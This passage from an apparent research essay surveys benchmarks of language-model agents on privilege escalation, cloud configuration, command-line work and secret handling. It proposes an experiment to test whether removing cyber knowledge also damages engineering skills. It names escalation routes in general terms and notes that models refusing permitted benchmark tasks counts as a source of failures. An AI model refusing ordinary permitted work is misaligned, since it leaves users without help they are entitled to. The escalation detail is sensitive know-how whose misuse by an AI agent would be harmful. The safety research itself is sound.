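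Lang and colleagues tested their models more thoroughly than most. About 8,000 of their attack questions describe a scenario and require the model to apply several ideas at once. They also used MT-Bench, which rates written answers, to check whether the altered models were still fluent. But the models only had to answer questions, while the engineer whose ordering service can't read its password has to run a command, find the one line of output that matters and decide what to check next. A model could answer a question about each of those steps and still get stuck when it has to carry them out.

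Agents do get stuck like this. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) gave models a Linux machine where one set-user-ID program could lead to root. The models reasoned correctly about such programs in general but overlooked the one listed in their own command output. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the testing company Irregular similarly thinks the gap between K3 and the strongest closed models has less to do with basic security knowledge than with reliability over long tasks.

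### Escalation on real machines

Privilege escalation has the most direct test of the three operations skills. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) introduced the test, and later studies use a set of 12 machines, each with one planted weakness. The agent logs in with an ordinary account and has to become root or find the root password. Three machines have unsafe set-user-ID programs or sudo rules, three have badly chosen or badly kept passwords, and three expose a credential another way. Two run a scheduled task unsafely, and one gives the account too much control over Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers.

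None of the 12 tasks requires the agent to exploit a memory error. The benchmark therefore covers misused permissions and exposed passwords, the areas where attacks overlap most with ordinary system administration.

| Who attempted it | Help | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A professional penetration tester | None | 75% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 33% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Hints and a step for reflecting on results | 83% |
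| GPT-4o | None | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hints, retrieved documents and four other aids | 67% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Further training on escalation | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 100% |

The last three rows come from *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, by Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026). They ran each model ten times per machine and counted the share of runs that reached root within 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues. Probst and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o and Llama, scored more generously, counting a machine as solved if any of three attempts worked.

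Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 runs, although Anthropic had tried to reduce its cyber abilities during training. A model can therefore keep basic privilege-escalation skills through such training, though the attempt didn't necessarily fail, since Anthropic may have been aiming at harder attacks. The perfect score also means that the benchmark is now too easy for strong models, so a removal method could make Opus 4.7 noticeably worse at escalation without lowering its score.

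The benchmark has no matching legitimate task, such as repairing the unsafe sudo rule while leaving the support staff able to do their jobs. A low score after the skills are removed therefore would not show how the removal affected the model's software engineering.

### Writing cloud configurations

Infrastructure code has several benchmarks, and an ordinary programming score is a poor substitute for them. GPT-4 solved 86.6% of the problems on a Python test but 19.36% of those on IaC-Eval, which asks for cloud configurations in Terraform, a widely used infrastructure language. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) notes that giving models relevant documentation helped more than the other standard techniques.

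In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) updated the benchmark to 186 tasks on Amazon's cloud. The model reads a description and writes a configuration, which then has to pass three checks:

1. Terraform accepts the syntax and the names of all the settings.
2. Terraform can work out a plan for creating the resources.
3. The plan satisfies a set of rules that express what the user wanted.

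GPT-5.4 passed all three checks on 62.4% of tasks at its first attempt, and GPT-4o on 41.4%. With access to the provider's documentation, GPT-4o reached 70.4%, and with up to three retries after error messages, 84.4%. Some of the remaining failures were due to gaps in the original descriptions, since about four fifths of the failures at the third check went away once the model could read the rules.

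Documentation also raised the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 14.0% to 45.7%. On the escalation benchmark, Probst and colleagues gave the similarly sized Qwen2.5 7B pages from two public collections of escalation techniques, plus four other aids, and its successes rose from one machine out of 12 to two. Taken at face value, these results show that documentation helps engineers much more than intruders, as supporters of removal need it to.

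However, the Terraform tasks specify exactly what to build, while an intruder first has to find a weakness. With hints about where to look, the same Qwen model solved eight machines. An engineer diagnosing a fault also has to search, so manuals may help much less with repairs than with building from a description.

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to daily work. It collects 100 changes to existing cloud code from 34 real projects, with tests that check permissions as well as resources. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34%, but the newest models tested date from 2025, so that score is mainly of historical interest.

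Neither benchmark deploys anything, so neither checks whether the ordering service gets its password. A configuration may also pass while granting far more access than it should. Security scanners can catch some of this excess access, and *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) runs two of them on model-written code.

*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) has the most relevant collection of cases. It contains 534 observations from a real AWS account, grouped into 13 scenario families. Five families involve gaining privileges, four involve exposing data or secrets, and four involve changing the access rules, including cutting a role down to the permissions it needs. The collection tests methods for scoring policy risk rather than agents, but many of its scenarios could become paired attack and repair tasks.

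### Command-line work

Terminal-Bench is the best-known test of agents on a command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests to check the result. According to Snorkel AI, 26 of the tasks cover software engineering, nine cover system administration and eight cover security.

Nine tasks are too few to detect a partial loss of skill. A model that failed two more of them would score 2.2 points lower overall, and the margin of error is 1.8 points for the leading score on the corrected version 2.1 (87.4%, by GPT-6 Astra).

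Version 4.0 has 66 harder tasks. In independent testing by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. These results support Moonshot's own scores for the model, but they don't show how much removing the security material harms software engineering.

Refusals are also a problem when testing an altered model with Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because models refused them, and says refusals still account for a large share of failures. A model that refuses to edit a permissions file scores zero, as does one that can't edit it. This difference matters a lot after skill removal, because developers can often fix excessive refusals with a little more training.

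*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so high scores may not carry over to routine work. ITBench, which Artificial Analysis also runs, is closer to an operations job. The agent reads alerts and records from a failed system and has to name the components responsible, such as a network policy, but it works from a saved snapshot and doesn't have to repair anything.

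### Secrets

Secret handling has the weakest tests. The available studies mostly examine the code that assistants write, not whether an agent can rotate a key without an outage. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the assistant writes a placeholder password so that the program will run, the developer replaces it with the real one, and nobody moves it out of the code. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) looks for hard-coded keys as a clear sign of insecure code, and warns that they are easy to miss in a quick review of an assistant's output.

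A model with these habits may still know how to write secure code. In *You still have to study* (2024), up to 65% of an assistant's code was insecure at first, but every assistant tested could improve its code, sometimes when simply asked to make it secure. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) cites other work in which such requests did not reliably help. A test of removal should therefore try each task with and without a reminder about security. If only the altered model leaves a password in the code after the reminder, the removal has probably taken away knowledge and not just a habit.

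### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study seems to have tested a model on realistic operations tasks both before and after removing its cyber knowledge, though the field moves fast and one may well exist. Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro come closest to a suitable pair for this comparison, but the company reported only how well they build exploits.

The experiment needs two models that are alike except for the removal. For unlearning, these are the model before and after. For data filtering, the developer has to train two models on the same amount of text, replacing whatever the filter took out of the second model's data. A third model, from which the same method has removed something unrelated, such as medicine, would also help. If that model gets worse at operations work too, the method is imprecise, and damage from removing the security skills is only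 weak evidence that they overlap with operations skills.

Each model would then attempt three sets of tasks on isolated machines:

- **Escalation:** for example, use an unsafe sudo rule to become root.
- **Legitimate operations:** on an identical machine, tighten that rule so that support staff can still restart their service and do nothing else.
- **Plain coding:** programming problems that involve no permissions, secrets or cloud accounts.

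For the operations tasks, an automatic check should confirm that the service works and that the repair grants no unnecessary rights. The researchers should count refusals separately. They would run everything once without documentation, once with manuals available, and once more after briefly retraining both models.

#### How many tasks it takes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model completes 70% of 200 operations tasks and the altered model completes 64%. If the two models attempt different samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

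$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. A fall of 6 points could easily be noise. Bringing the standard error down to 2 points would take about 1,100 tasks per model, several times as many as any of the benchmarks above.

Giving both models the same tasks is much cheaper, because tasks that both solve or both fail add no noise to the comparison. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the original solves and $c$ the share that only the altered model solves. Then

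$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks. If the original alone solves 20 of the 200 and the altered model alone solves 8, the fall is still 6 points but the standard error is only 2.6. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. About 340 tasks would be enough to reach 2 points. Jouini compares models in this way on the Terraform tasks.

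That number is for operations work as a whole. Measuring privilege escalation, secret handling and cloud provisioning separately would take about 340 tasks each. It is easy to generate hundreds of variants automatically, as Normann and colleagues did for their training machines, but 340 variants of ten faults mostly measure how well a model handles those ten faults.

The formulas also leave out differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same text with different random starting points won't score exactly the same, so a filtering study should train at least one extra copy of the unfiltered model to see how much scores vary between runs.

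#### Which results would favour which view

All the scores in this table are invented percentages. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the score with manuals available.

| Model | Escalation | Operations | Coding | Escalation after retraining | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 / 85 | 70 / 78 | 75 | 88 | Baseline |
| Altered, case A | 20 / 28 | 69 / 77 | 75 | 30 | The skills can be removed |
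| Altered, case B | 25 / 32 | 35 / 45 | 74 | 33 | They are largely the same skills as engineering |
| Altered, case C | 74 / 80 | 69 / 77 | 75 | 86 | The model worked the skill out again, or never lost it |
| Altered, case D | 20 / 76 | 45 / 74 | 75 | 84 | Manuals restore whatever removal takes away |
| Altered, case E | 20 / 24 | 69 / 77 | 75 | 85 | The method may only have hidden the skill |

The conclusion in case B holds only if the third model, which lost medicine instead, keeps its operations score.

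To tell the two explanations of case C apart, the researchers would first have to confirm that the model can't answer questions about the removed material.

The more modest proposal is to withhold exploit building and keep everything else. If this works, scores should fall on escalation tasks that require exploiting a software flaw and stay high on those that involve a misconfigured permission. The escalation set therefore needs plenty of both kinds of task, but the 12 machines have only misconfigured permissions.

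Retraining results are the hardest to interpret, because privilege escalation is cheap to teach from scratch. Normann and colleagues spent about $121 on computing to raise Qwen3 4B's score from 40.8% to 93.3%. If a model recovered the skill after the same training, as in case E, that wouldn't prove the skill had been hidden.

Sondej and Yang's stricter test, which checks for knowledge that the retraining didn't cover, could work for escalation too. Normann and colleagues left the Docker weakness out of their training, and the trained small model reached root on that machine in only 2 of 10 runs, but in every run on the other 11 machines. Training on other weaknesses evidently taught it little about this one. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the extra training, succeeded in all 10 runs on the Docker machine, probably because it already knew more about Docker.

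Researchers could retrain a stripped model in the same way on every kind of weakness but one, then compare it with the original model on the one they left out.
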